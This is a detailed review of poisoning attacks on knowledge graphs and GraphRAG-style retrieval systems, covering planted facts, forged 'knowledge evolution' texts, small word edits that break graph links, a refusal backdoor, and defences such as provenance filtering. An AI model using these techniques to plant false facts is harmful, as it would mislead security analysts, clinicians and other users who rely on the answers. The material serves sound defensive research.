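These ideal positions are useful only if some set of facts would produce them. ROAR therefore goes through possible facts about the entities near the trigger and scores each by how well it agrees with those positions. It considers only plausible facts, meaning that the graph must already contain the same relation between entities of the same categories. For example, it can consider the claim that BrickerBot, malware that permanently disables devices, launches DDoS attacks, because the graph already links other malware to such attacks. ROAR keeps the highest-scoring facts, 100 by default, and the attacker plants them in sources that the graph's operator collects.

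ROAR finds misleading evidence by working backwards from the answer the attacker wants. If that answer is "credential reset", it looks for malware that a credential reset does stop, such as Miori, and then for something Miori does, such as remote code execution. The attacker adds that behaviour to their own program. The analyst now asks about malware that targets BusyBox, disables devices and executes code remotely, and the added behaviour shifts the result of the intersection step towards Miori and its remedy. ROAR tailors the misleading evidence to each query, so the attacker has to anticipate what the analyst will ask. This is easier for a malware author, because the query describes the author's own program.

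### How well the attack worked

Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on threat hunting, medical decisions and general knowledge. The threat graph had 178,000 entities and 996,000 facts, and the medical graph had 85,000 entities and 5.6 million facts. For each type of query, they chose a trigger and an answer that the clean system ranked low. In the medical case, the trigger was a sore throat and the planted treatment was throat lozenges. The table gives the share of target queries that returned the attacker's answer in the top five.

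| Query | No attack | Planted facts | Misleading evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Mitigation | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Treatment | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| General knowledge (Freebase) | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| General knowledge (WordNet) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Under the combined attack, the planted treatment ranked first in at least 42% of treatment queries. This follows from the average of 1/rank for the attacker's answer, which was 0.71, because an answer in second place or lower contributes at most 0.5 to that average. First place matters because an answer that is only in the top five may not change a doctor's decision. Accuracy on other queries fell by at most 0.05 in every setting, a drop that an operator could easily overlook.

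Xi and colleagues also tested an attacker who wants any wrong answer. The combined attack cut the share of vulnerability queries with the correct answer in the top five from 0.98 to 0.06. Planted facts alone cut it only to 0.72. The combined attack was much weaker on treatment queries, where the share fell from 0.78 to 0.45. Each treatment in the medical graph is linked to about 16 diagnoses on average, which seems to make it easy to get a false treatment into the top answers but hard to remove the correct one.

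Queries with more separate conditions were harder to corrupt because each condition further constrains the answer. Longer chains were easier to corrupt because small errors build up with every projection. An analyst can gain some protection by listing more independent observations, as long as the attacker did not supply them.

The attacker's knowledge of the graph matters up to a point. The surrogate contained 70% of the facts in the threat graph and 50% in the others, and increasing the overlap made little difference. Success dropped sharply when the overlap fell below about 50% for threat hunting and 30% for the other graphs. In one general-knowledge test, the success rate for planted facts fell by more than 0.39. These results may make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. Xi and colleagues made each surrogate by deleting random facts from the real graph, so everything left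 in it was correct and used the same names. Someone who pieces a graph together from blogs and news reports would also collect facts that the target lacks.

The attacks were also weaker when the attacker guessed the wrong type of embedding. The combined attack then raised the share for vulnerability queries by 0.34 instead of 0.66, and for treatment queries by 0.59 instead of 0.87. Xi and colleagues describe this as successful transfer between models, which is fair for treatment queries. But planted facts alone raised the share for vulnerability queries by only 0.14, down from 0.50, so keeping the model secret gives an operator some protection.

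### Two defences against ROAR

Xi and colleagues first tried to filter out planted facts by removing the facts that fit worst with their surroundings in the embedding space. Removing the worst 30% instead of the worst 10% cut the success of planted facts on vulnerability queries by a further 0.23, but it also seriously reduced accuracy on ordinary queries. The share of ordinary vulnerability queries with a correct answer in the top five fell from 1.00 without the filter to 0.93 after removing 10% of the facts and 0.72 after removing 30%. For diagnosis queries, it fell from 0.87 to 0.67. In the threat graph, removing 30% means discarding about 299,000 facts to catch some of the attacker's 100. The filter weakened the combined attack less because the misleading evidence made up for the lost facts.

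An attacker who knew about the filter could probably do better. The filter scores facts with the same formula that ROAR uses to choose them, but it measures how well they fit the entities' actual positions rather than the positions the attacker wants. The attacker could run the filter on the surrogate and discard any candidate facts it would remove. Xi and colleagues did not test this.

Their other defence was adversarial training on sample queries with misleading evidence added. It weakened backdoor attacks, especially when the training queries contained more misleading evidence than the attacker used. It was much less effective against an attacker who would accept any wrong answer, because the training covers only some of the ways to be wrong. It did nothing against planted facts alone, which leave the query unchanged. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Xi, Pang and colleagues,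 2021), an earlier version of the study, reported that the two defences reinforce each other. An operator who can accept the loss of accuracy should therefore use both, though neither provides a certified guarantee of robustness.

### One false abstract among 3.8 million papers

ROAR inserts its facts directly into the graph, but a real attacker usually has to get them past the software that extracts facts from text. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, tested this step with a system called Scorpius, which tries to make a drug look relevant to a disease. Scorpius first picks a link to add to the graph. The link need not join the drug and the disease directly, since an indirect link may be harder to detect. ChatGPT then writes a paper abstract that implies the link, and a smaller biomedical language model rewrites the abstract so that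 the extraction software picks up the link and the text looks less like ChatGPT's.

Yang and colleagues mixed the result with 3,818,528 real abstracts and rebuilt the graph. A single false abstract moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs they tested from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The size of the collection gave little protection because most drugs appear in only a small part of it. As in the BusyBox example, entities with few facts were easiest to move, and rare and new drugs were the most vulnerable. Larger graphs with more kinds of entity were harder to manipulate, and a graph built from preprints was easier to manipulate than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers.

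The defences had results similar to those of the ROAR filter. At its strictest setting, a detector for suspicious links greatly reduced the attack's effect, but it also removed many real links and made the graph less useful. A detector based on GPT-4 missed 78.2% of the false abstracts at its strict setting. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might do better, but attackers can use newer models too.

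### False reports in threat-intelligence feeds

Security teams increasingly use software to read threat intelligence, meaning reports on attackers and their methods. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) study attacks that use text written by language models against this software in *False Alarms, Real Damage*. They note that the software draws on social networks, forums and blogs, where an attacker can post a false report.

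Attackers also plant false evidence in the malware itself. In 2018, the makers of the Olympic Destroyer malware designed it to resemble the Lazarus Group's work, to mislead investigators about who was responsible. Later analysis attributed it to another group, Sandworm. The case shows that malware authors will add misleading features, as ROAR's second version requires, but it doesn't show that anyone has attacked a knowledge graph this way.

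Jin and Shin (2026), in *ARBITRA*, use this case to motivate a test of software that extracts attack techniques from reports by matching each report to entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE. They altered the reports by adding unsupported claims, mixing in passages from unrelated reports, or rewording the descriptions of real techniques to make them harder to recognise.

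Their own system, ARBITRA, has three language models read each report and propose techniques. It accepts any technique that all three propose. For the rest, the models give arguments for and against based on the report, and the system weighs these to decide. On clean reports, 72% of the techniques it extracted were correct, against 34% for GPT-5.5. Unsupported claims reduced these figures to 66% and 27%. Rewording instead reduced the share of real techniques that ARBITRA found from 64% to 55%, because the system can't consider a technique that none of the models proposed.

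GPT-5.5 scored only 34% on clean reports, so about two thirds of the techniques it extracted were wrong even without tampering. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) attributes such errors to irrelevant material. A report on one attack often mentions other groups and earlier incidents, and the model confuses them with the attack being described. If an operator's graph already contains many accidental errors, a planted one will be hard to spot.

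ARBITRA checks whether a report supports a claim, so a wholly invented report with consistent details should pass. These tests did not cover that case or include attacks tailored to ARBITRA. A false claim that all three models accept also skips the argument.

Detecting an invented report requires comparing it with outside information. *KGV* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with a knowledge graph to assess whether threat intelligence is credible, and reports an F1 score 5.7% higher than that of earlier fact-checking methods. Such a check works only if the attacker has not also corrupted the material it relies on. In medicine, NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, is developing a way to screen language models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph. The method reached 91.9% sensitivity in a simulation, but an attacker who poisoned the graph could make it approve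 false answers or reject true ones.

### Newer question-answering systems

Since ROAR, much of the research has moved from embedding-only systems to ones that retrieve part of a graph and pass it to a language model. *A Large Language Model Based Method for Complex Logical Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025), for example, splits a logical query into a chain of simpler questions and has a language model answer each from the retrieved facts.

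These systems remain sensitive to how a question is worded. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, studied a system that identifies the entities in a question, retrieves the facts connected to them, finds candidate answers with a graph neural network and writes the reply with a language model. They reworded questions without changing the correct answer, for instance by reversing the order of the steps or adding an unnecessary condition. Accuracy on one set of complex questions fell from 52.9% to 0.68%.

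The retrieval step caused the drop in accuracy, which returned to 52.8% when Kumar and Mishra gave the system the facts retrieved for the original question along with the reworded one. The correct answer was present in 74% of the failed retrievals, but the network could no longer reach it by the right path. EPR-KGQA, which retrieves facts by matching patterns, kept almost all its accuracy, so a change of design can remove this weakness with few drawbacks. People who reword their own questions harm nobody else, so the result matters for security mainly where an attacker can shape another person's question, as a malware author can.

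Some newer systems still use embeddings and feed them directly into a language model as part of its prompt. *BadSKP* (2026) describes a backdoor for this design that causes a refusal or an irrelevant answer to any question about a chosen entity. In one version the attacker can only poison the graph, while in a stronger one they also tamper with the component that produces the embeddings, which requires access that many operators would not give an outsider.

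### Known deployments

Companies use knowledge graphs in both fields. *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, from the security company SentinelOne, describes using language models to turn written threat reports into structured data. In medicine, Yang and colleagues report that researchers used Standigm ASK in drug discovery for a lung disease, and that the company MindRank used a graph called PharmKG in developing a drug candidate. A false link could waste laboratory time in such projects, but a highly ranked drug would still go through experiments and clinical trials before reaching patients.

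There is less evidence that companies answer live queries using the method that ROAR attacks. Xi and colleagues call the use of knowledge graphs in threat hunting an early-stage practice and give the security platform LogRhythm as an example. The documents they cite describe LogRhythm's use of ATT&CK but do not establish that it answers questions with embeddings. They built their threat graph from ATT&CK and public vulnerability databases, whose maintainers review entries, so an outsider would find it much harder to plant 100 facts there than in the open reports they assume an attacker would use. The danger is greatest for operators who add facts from such reports automatically, but none of these studies attacked such a system in live use.

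## Poisoned documents that corrupt a language model's knowledge graph

GraphRAG uses a language model to extract triples from documents, usually without anyone checking them. An attacker who can add a document can therefore put false facts into the graph, and one who can change the wording of existing documents can make true facts disappear. The same extraction step makes threat-intelligence graphs vulnerable to false reports.

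### From text to graph to answer

Plain RAG splits documents into short chunks, finds the chunks most similar to the question, and gives them to a language model. It works poorly when the answer depends on several documents and one of them shares few words with the question. GraphRAG, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, connects the documents in advance.

Suppose a report states that the malware Stuxnet uses DLL injection, which forces a legitimate program to load malicious code. An unrelated manual explains that security staff can detect DLL injection by monitoring which code libraries each program loads. A user asks how to detect the technique that Stuxnet uses. GraphRAG gets to the answer in six steps:

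1. The software splits both documents into chunks.
2. A language model reads each chunk and extracts entities and relations. The report yields (Stuxnet, uses, DLL injection) and the manual yields (DLL injection, detected by, library monitoring).
3. The software merges these small graphs. Both contain DLL injection, so they join at that node.
4. A clustering algorithm divides the merged graph into communities, which are groups of closely linked nodes, and a language model writes a summary of each.
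5. When the question arrives, the system retrieves the relevant part of the graph. Local search looks for the nodes and edges most similar to the question, while global search looks for the communities with the most relevant summaries.
6. A language model answers from what the system retrieved, in this case "library monitoring".

The first four steps take place before anyone asks a question. As *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* puts it formally, the merged graph is

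G = f(c₁) ∪ f(c₂) ∪ … ∪ f(c_m)

where c₁ to c_m are the chunks and f is the extraction step. In plain RAG, a false chunk does harm only when a search returns it. In GraphRAG, its triples join a graph that serves every later question, including questions about other documents, and they stay there until the operator removes them or rebuilds the graph.

Other developers have produced variants. LightRAG is a lighter design that stores the graph beside a conventional search index and can combine results from both. HippoRAG 2 organises the graph as long-term memory.

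### Why the graph looked safer at first

PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, targets plain RAG. Each planted text begins with wording that resembles the target question, so that the search will find it, and then supports the false answer. When Liang and colleagues tried the attack on cybersecurity questions, it succeeded on 97.4% of them under plain RAG and 68.4% under GraphRAG.

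They attribute the difference partly to the extraction step. The language model that answers the question doesn't receive the planted text itself, only the relations that another model call extracted from it, merged with relations from genuine documents. An opening that only repeats the question contains no fact, so it adds nothing to the graph. They also attribute the difference to GraphRAG's retrieval, which ranks well-connected nodes higher. DLL injection might have links to dozens of malware families, detection methods and remedies, while a newly planted entity has one or two links and ranks low.

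Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation in *KEPo* and add that the planted claims tend to form small communities cut off from the rest of the graph. They also argue that extraction removes many hidden commands because an instruction to ignore earlier requirements contains no entities or relations to extract.

However, this protection was accidental. Nothing in the pipeline checks whether a relation is true, and an attack that still succeeds on two thirds of questions is serious. An attacker could also use both reasons to improve the attack, by planting text that states clear relations and connects them to nodes that are already important in the graph.

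### One false relation, many wrong answers

Liang and colleagues' attack, GragPoison, does both. It also exploits the fact that different questions often depend on the same relation. They illustrate it with Stuxnet, and the example above can serve as a simplified version.

Suppose users will ask how to detect the technique Stuxnet uses, how to mitigate it, and which other malware uses it. To answer each question, the system first follows the graph's relation from Stuxnet to DLL injection. The attacker adds a document from which the software extracts a competing relation, (Stuxnet, uses, process hollowing). Process hollowing is a real technique in which malware replaces the contents of a running program, and the graph already holds correct information on how to detect and mitigate it and which malware uses it. If the system follows the false relation, it retrieves this correct information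 about the wrong technique, so all three answers are wrong. PoisonedRAG would need a separate set of texts for each question.

The false relation still has to outrank the true one in retrieval, so the attacker plants further relations to support it. These might connect process hollowing to other things the graph associates with Stuxnet, such as the industrial controllers it attacked. If DLL injection has four links in that part of the graph and process hollowing has only the planted one, retrieval will probably rank DLL injection higher. With five supporting relations, process hollowing would have six links and could outrank it. A language model then writes a coherent narrative that mixes the planted relations with true statements.

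GragPoison succeeded on up to 98% of target questions when the attacker knew the chain of relations behind each question. Any wrong answer counted as a success. In the default setting, where the attacker has to guess the chain from the question, the best result was 96.4%, so knowing the chain made little difference. The attack needed roughly 16% to 58% less planted text than earlier attacks, depending on the test.

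### A forged history

A planted relation like the one about Stuxnet contradicts the genuine documents, and a language model given both versions may use the true one. Chen and colleagues' attack, KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison), avoids this conflict by presenting the false fact as the latest development in a true story.

In an invented example, a system is asked which drug doctors should prescribe for a certain condition and correctly answers drug A. The attacker publishes a text saying that drug A was the recommended treatment in 2019, that a later trial found problems with it, and that a committee replaced it with drug B this year. Another passage gives background from before 2019. The true statement about drug A connects the planted text to the genuine part of the graph, and the dates lead the language model to treat drug B as the current recommendation. A rule that checks for contradictions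 would find none, because both recommendations can be true at different times.

Chen and colleagues explain the effect with a measure called conditional perplexity, which is lower when text Y is a more predictable continuation of text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to Y after reading X, and |Y| is the length of Y in tokens (words or parts of words). A bare false claim of ten tokens with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ given the known facts has a perplexity of 10², or 100. If a forged history of ten tokens with a probability of 10⁻¹² comes before the claim and makes it almost certain, the perplexity of the whole text is 10^(12/20), or about 4.

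This explanation is weaker than it looks because longer text lowers perplexity by itself. If the history were as improbable as the bare claim, at 10⁻²⁰, the perplexity would still fall from 100 to 10 because the text is twice as long. Removing parts of the forgery gives better evidence. On questions about stories in LightRAG's local search, KEPo's success rate fell from 63% to about 46% when either half of the history was removed, and to 37% when both were.

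The attack takes few resources. Planted texts of about 100 words achieved most of the effect. When Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, instead of GPT-4o to write the texts, the attack's success rate on the same story questions fell only from 63% to 61% in local search, but from 51% to 41% in global search. Linking the planted texts for several questions so that they supported one another raised the average success rate by only about one or two percentage points.

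### How much protection remains

Chen and colleagues also ran the older attacks on the same systems, using medical questions, story questions and multi-step general-knowledge questions. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer supported the attacker's chosen claim. The table gives averages over the three sets. CorruptRAG is a refined version of PoisonedRAG, also designed for plain RAG.

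| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40% | 54% | 54% | 72% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 11% | 19% | 11% | 32% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33% | 58% | 49% | 65% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27% | 42% | 37% | 50% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 46% | 52% | 47% | 62% |

Every attack, including the two designed for graphs, did worse on every graph-based system than on plain RAG. Global search was the hardest to corrupt because it ranks whole communities, and a short planted text has little influence on the summary of a large community. KEPo reached only 10% in GraphRAG's global search on the general-knowledge questions. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis, describes the consensus that the graph is a second attack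 surface, not a second line of defence. These results suggest it is both. The graph makes it harder to plant a chosen answer, but it also allows attacks that plain RAG does not face, such as corrupting the answers to many questions through one relation.

GragPoison's results are much lower here than the 98% its designers reported. One likely reason is that Liang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, including a confused answer that named neither technique, which Chen and colleagues counted as a failure. The questions also differed, and an attack that relies on shared relations loses its main advantage if few questions share any. Chen and colleagues also had no particular reason to tune a rival method for its best results. Still, CorruptRAG, which ignores the graph, matched or beat GragPoison on all five graph-based set-ups. According to the thesis, researchers have tested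 each graph attack on its own systems and by its own definition of success, and its aim is to compare shared-relation poisoning with ordinary planted passages under equal conditions.

### Small edits to existing text

The attacks described so far add documents. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* presents two attacks, one targeted and one untargeted, in which the attacker can only change a few words in documents the operator already trusts.

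The targeted one, TKPA, looks for the place where an edit would affect the answer most. It identifies an entity in the question and scores each community that contains it:

V = (1 + D)(1 + B) / log(1 + L)

D is the number of links the entity has within the community. B is its betweenness, which measures how often the shortest routes between other nodes pass through it. L is the length of the community's summary. An entity with five links and a betweenness of 0.4, in a community with a summary of length 200, scores 6 × 1.4 / ln 201, or about 1.6. With two links, a betweenness of 0.1 and a summary of length 1,000, it scores about 0.5. The attacker prefers the community with the higher score because the entity dominates a short summary there, so a small edit can change much of what the system reads.

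Within that community, TKPA collects the chunks that mention the entity and its immediate neighbours. It ranks them by their centrality in the graph, similarity to the question and emotional tone, weighting centrality most. A language model then rewrites the top few so that they read naturally but imply a different answer. Rewriting one chunk changed 56% of target answers as intended, rewriting two changed 81% and rewriting three changed 91%. Rewriting more than three added little.

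The researchers tested TKPA on *The Little Prince* and on two Wikipedia pages, about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Japan's asset price bubble. The success rate was 93.1% for the book and 91.3% on average. PoisonedRAG averaged 70.4% on the same material, close to what Liang and colleagues found. Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so a single answer changes its success rate by three to five percentage points.

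The untargeted attack, UKPA, does not target a particular question. It changes the referring expressions that the software relies on in the merging step. If an editor replaces "it" with "the tool" in a sentence about Stuxnet, a person will still understand the paragraph, but the software may create a new node called "the tool" and attach DLL injection to it. The graph then loses the route from Stuxnet to DLL injection, even though the text contains no false statement. UKPA uses a language model to propose small rewordings of each chunk, extracts triples from each version, and favors the rewording that changes those triples most while keeping the meaning similar.

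After 60 words of the Wikipedia page on the Russo-Ukrainian War were changed, Microsoft's GraphRAG produced a graph with 327 nodes instead of 347, but only 56% of the original nodes and 28% of the original edges remained. Some of this difference may have arisen without the changes, since a language model can extract different triples each time it reads the same text. Accuracy on questions fell from 95% to 50% in GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% in LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to what they refer to, reduced accuracy only to 85% in both systems. These accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with a test of 20 questions, where a fall from 95% to 50% would be a difference of nine answers.

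The study reports that TKPA changed less than 0.06% of the text and UKPA less than 0.05%. The TKPA figure is based on its smallest edit, which changed 48 words. On average, TKPA changed 155 words in the book and more than 300 in each Wikipedia page, or up to 0.8% of the text. The word totals used to calculate these percentages also look wrong. *The Little Prince* has about 17,000 words in English, so the study's figure of 94,496 words is probably a character count, and the true percentages would be several times higher. Even so, 60 altered words are few enough for a reader to miss.

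LogicPoison, another attack of this kind, swaps entities of the same type. In the Stuxnet report, the attacker might swap DLL injection with a technique that the text attributes to other malware. Each sentence stays grammatical and plausible, and the graph keeps about the same number of nodes and edges. But the swap removes the true route from the question to its answer, so the system cannot choose the true relation unless another document also states it. GragPoison leaves the true route in place and must add another that the system is more likely to choose.

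### False triples in a ready-made graph

Some systems skip extraction and have a language model answer from an existing knowledge graph, such as Wikidata, the public database that supports Wikipedia. *RAG Safety* studies an attacker who inserts triples directly into such a graph. Its example question is which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in. The true chain runs from the film to Manchester, Massachusetts, and then to the United States. One added triple falsely places this Manchester in England. As in the Stuxnet example, the false link leads into true ones, which creates a second chain that ends in the United Kingdom.

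The attacker builds such chains automatically. A language model proposes five wrong but plausible answers to each question, and a second model, trained on the graph, suggests sequences of relations that could lead to an answer. The attacker follows each sequence through real facts until the last step, then adds a triple linking the entity reached there to a wrong answer. The added triples use only entities and relations already in the graph, and each question receives at most 20 of them, among about 4,200 genuine triples.

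The experiments used two standard sets of questions based on Freebase. On the easier set, the RoG system gave exactly the right set of answers to 46% of questions before the attack and to 9% afterwards. Random false triples reduced the figure only to 41%. The attack hurt three other systems less: SubgraphRAG fell from 51% to 28%, GCR from 44% to 35%, and G-retriever from 32% to 26%.

Exact match is a strict measure because many questions have several correct answers and one extra wrong answer counts as failure. After the attack, RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 76% of questions, down from 86%. When asked which language people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office, it answered Spanish before the attack and Italian, German, French and Spanish afterward. Inserting triples adds false answers more easily than it removes true ones, as the attacks on treatment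 queries in the previous section also showed. A user might notice that such a list makes no sense, but would be less likely to doubt a single wrong answer. RoG listed a false answer first for 43% of questions.

The false triples got through retrieval easily. For more than 95% of questions, RoG retrieved at least one false triple that led to a planted answer. The language model that writes the answer sometimes ignored these triples, apparently because it had already learned the correct facts in training. SubgraphRAG used only about half of the false triples it retrieved on the harder set. An operator cannot rely on the model to ignore false triples about private or recent facts, which it could not have learned in training.

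GCR probably resisted poisoning better than RoG because of the way it selects chains of facts and offers candidate answers. The researchers suggest a different reason, which is that GCR has a general-purpose model choose the final answer, while RoG leaves this to the model trained on the graph. But when they replaced RoG's answering model with general-purpose models, poisoning still cut exact matches from 41% to 9% with GPT-4 and from 42% to 12% with DeepSeek-V3.

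The attack may be harder in practice than these results suggest. Each question came with its own small extract from Freebase, so the false triples competed with a few thousand facts close to the question's subject. In a live system, the retriever may have to search the whole graph.

### What each attacker needs

| Attack | Change to the data | Must the attacker know the questions? | Other requirements |
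|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Add text | Yes | None in its basic form |
| GragPoison | Add text | Yes | A guess at the relations behind them |
| KEPo | Add text | Yes | The system's current answers |
| TKPA | Edit existing text | Yes | The graph, or a close copy |
| UKPA | Edit existing text | No | The text itself |
| LogicPoison | Edit existing text | Yes, to cut the route to a chosen answer | The text itself |
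| Triple insertion (*RAG Safety*) | Add triples | Yes, but not the correct answers | Permission to read and write the graph |

TKPA's entry differs from its designers' description because they assume the attacker has no access to the graph, yet the method uses the graph's communities and links to choose its edits. Chen and colleagues left TKPA out of their comparison for this reason. An attacker who could read all the documents could run the same software on them and get a similar graph, though probably not an identical one.

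Most of the attacks require the attacker to know the questions. *MIRAGE* (2025) argues that this assumption rarely holds in real attacks, and shows that an attacker can poison plain RAG without knowing the queries. The assumption is easier to meet for graphs, because the attacker needs to know the subject of a question more than its exact wording. For example, an attacker can predict that analysts will ask how to stop a new piece of malware. Chen and colleagues found that rewording the questions barely affected KEPo.

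### Open web collections

Adding text is the most realistic capability for an attacker on the open web, where anyone can publish a page. The attacker must still get the operator's crawler to collect the page, which is easy if the crawler follows links or searches by topic, and hard if the operator collects only from a fixed list of publishers. KEPo also requires answers from the system, which anyone can get if the system is a public chatbot.

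An attacker can realistically edit pages mainly on wikis and on sites they control. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, and volunteers may reverse a change before the crawler arrives. They are more likely to notice a rewritten claim about a financial crisis than a pronoun changed to "the tool", so UKPA's edits are the easiest to hide. These edits are also the hardest to carry out on a large scale. If one long page takes 60 changed words, a collection of 10,000 similar pages would take about 600,000 for the same overall damage. UKPA could spoil the answers on one topic, but it is a poor way to sabotage a web-scale graph.

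The test collections for TKPA and UKPA were tiny, and a fact that appears on hundreds of pages should be much harder to distort than one that appears once. But obscure subjects, like the rare drugs in Yang and colleagues' study, remain vulnerable. A new software flaw or a small company may have only a handful of pages about it, and an attacker can write several more in an afternoon.

Whether an attacker can insert triples directly depends on the graph. The public can add triples to Wikidata, but an outsider cannot add them directly to a graph that an operator extracts from web pages and keeps on its own servers.

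### Private collections

A company that indexes only its own files excludes most of these attackers, but those files often include text from outsiders, such as customers' emails and support requests, suppliers' contracts and product data, and applicants' CVs. If the software indexes these automatically, their senders can add text just as someone who publishes a web page can. They may also know what staff will ask. For example, a supplier can expect a purchasing department to ask whether its parts meet a safety standard, and could send a document with a forged history of how the parts were certified. The supplier doesn't need to query the system for the current answer, because it already knows that the parts are not certified.

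Outsiders would find the other attacks much harder because they cannot read the collection, so they cannot reproduce its graph for TKPA or look for the pronouns that the graph's connections depend on. Employees often can read it, and many organisations let large numbers of staff edit shared documents. An employee also knows which questions colleagues ask and which files matter. A company wiki usually has fewer people watching for bad edits than Wikipedia does. An employee with write access to the graph database can change the graph directly, without editing any documents.

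Private collections also tend to state each fact only once or twice. If a single maintenance manual records which valve a pump needs, an attacker who swaps two part numbers in that manual removes the correct fact from the graph. The language model cannot correct the error from its own knowledge, because its training data did not include the manual.

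## Defences that filter or repair a poisoned graph

An operator can look for poison in the documents, the finished graph, the part of the graph retrieved for a question, or the answer. Most methods that check whether content looks false have failed. Methods that rely on the content's source work much better, but they can still miss planted facts when software merges many documents into one graph.

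### Judging the text and the answer

Liang and colleagues tried four common defences against GragPoison, which plants one false relation to corrupt the answers to many questions. One defence reworded the user's question before the search, in case the attack depended on the exact wording. GPT-4o wrote five variants of each question, but the attack success rate fell by at most 2.9 percentage points, because a reworded question about Stuxnet, for example, still leads to the same node in the graph.

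Another defence was to let the model use its own knowledge. Under GraphRAG's standard prompt, the model must leave out anything the retrieved evidence does not support. Removing that restriction lowered the attack success rate by 0.9 to 5.8 points. Liang and colleagues also had the system answer each question three times and compared the reasoning, since a conflict between planted and genuine text might make the reasoning unstable. This stopped roughly 10% of attacks on geographic and medical questions but was ineffective on cybersecurity questions.

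The last was a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds unusually hard to predict. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random poisoned text as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.53 on poison written by GPT-4o. Guessing at random would score 0.5. On poison from Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, the AUC rose to 0.68, but catching 80% of the poison meant flagging 60% of the clean text. *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) reports similar AUCs of 0.54 and 0.64 on two sets of questions, using poison written by GPT-5-mini.

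Small edits to existing text are even harder to detect. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, perplexity filters and language-model detectors achieved F1 scores of only 0.04 to 0.13. These methods examine one passage at a time, while the damage appears only when the software joins the passages into a graph. An operator who has kept the original documents can find every edit by exact comparison, but this also flags every legitimate update.

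Users cannot rely on the model's stated confidence either. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a thesis that tests attacks and defences on UK building regulations, had the model rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. With a poisoned index, the model still gave 75% of its answers the top rating, but only 62% of those were correct, compared with 91% of top-rated answers with a clean index.

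### Cleaning the graph

Some of the best evidence on cleaning a poisoned graph comes from AURA, a system in which the owner does the poisoning. Wang, Lv and colleagues (*Making Theft Useless*, 2026) designed it to protect companies whose knowledge graphs might be stolen. The owner adds plausible false facts to the graph and gives every node and edge an encrypted tag that records whether it is real. The owner's system decrypts the tags and discards the false facts before they reach the language model. A thief without the key has to find the false facts by other means, as an operator with a poisoned graph would.

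Wang and colleagues added 252,145 false triples to a graph about films and tried several cleaning methods. A detector that looks for unusual patterns of links found 4.1% of them, and one that looks for triples whose meaning does not fit their surroundings found 3.3%. SEKA, an established method that combines both approaches, removed 5.5%.

In the hardest test, the thief had an embedding model trained on the original, clean graph and deleted every triple that it scored as implausible. This removed 19.8% of the false triples. Of the questions that the original graph answered correctly, the stolen graph answered 94.7% wrongly before cleaning and still answered 82.3% wrongly afterwards. Few operators would have a model trained on a graph they knew to be clean, and anyone who still had that graph could restore it.

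AURA is a demanding test because it generates false facts by two methods and keeps the most damaging ones. The link-pattern detector found 21% of the false facts when Wang and colleagues generated them with only a language model, and the detector for meaning found 29% when they used only link prediction. These detectors would therefore catch more false facts from an attacker who used only one method, but they would still miss most of them.

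The owner, by contrast, removed every false fact and got the same answers as from the original graph, with each question taking at most 14% longer. The tags let the owner do this without judging which facts looked plausible.

### Trusting the source

Most operators have no such tags, but they may know which sources they trust. Liang and colleagues added a sentence to each text rating its trustworthiness as 5/5 for clean sources and 3/5 for questionable ones. GragPoison's success rate on general-knowledge questions fell from 89.2% to 45.7%, a far larger drop than with any of the other four defences.

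But the testers already knew which sources were doubtful. An operator has to assign scores in advance, and a forged document from a trusted supplier would get the highest score. Even with correct labels, nearly half of the attacks succeeded, because the model still received the planted text and could rely on it.

The thesis tested a stricter approach, in which the operator keeps a manifest of approved files and their digital fingerprints. A provenance filter ranks passages from any other file so low that they do not reach the model. The thesis compared this filter with a graph check and an answer check. The graph check removes relations that contradict a table of 145 authoritative values, such as the minimum width of a staircase. The answer check uses a small language model to test whether each sentence follows from the source it cites, and withholds the answer if any does not.

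The table shows results against an attack modelled on GragPoison, with 72 poisoned questions and 78 others. An attack counted as successful only if the answer left out the correct value and gave the attacker's.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Poisoned questions refused | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 42% | 0% | 90% |
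| Provenance filter | 2% | 86% | 0% | 92% |
| Graph check | 17% | 45% | 0% | 87% |
| Answer check | 5% | 5% | 72% | 15% |
| Provenance filter and answer check | 0% | 19% | 77% | 32% |

The defence in the last row has the lowest attack success rate, but it reached zero partly by refusing to answer most questions, so an engineer would get little use from it. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a defence for plain RAG, guards against this by requiring a minimum accuracy as well as a low attack success rate.

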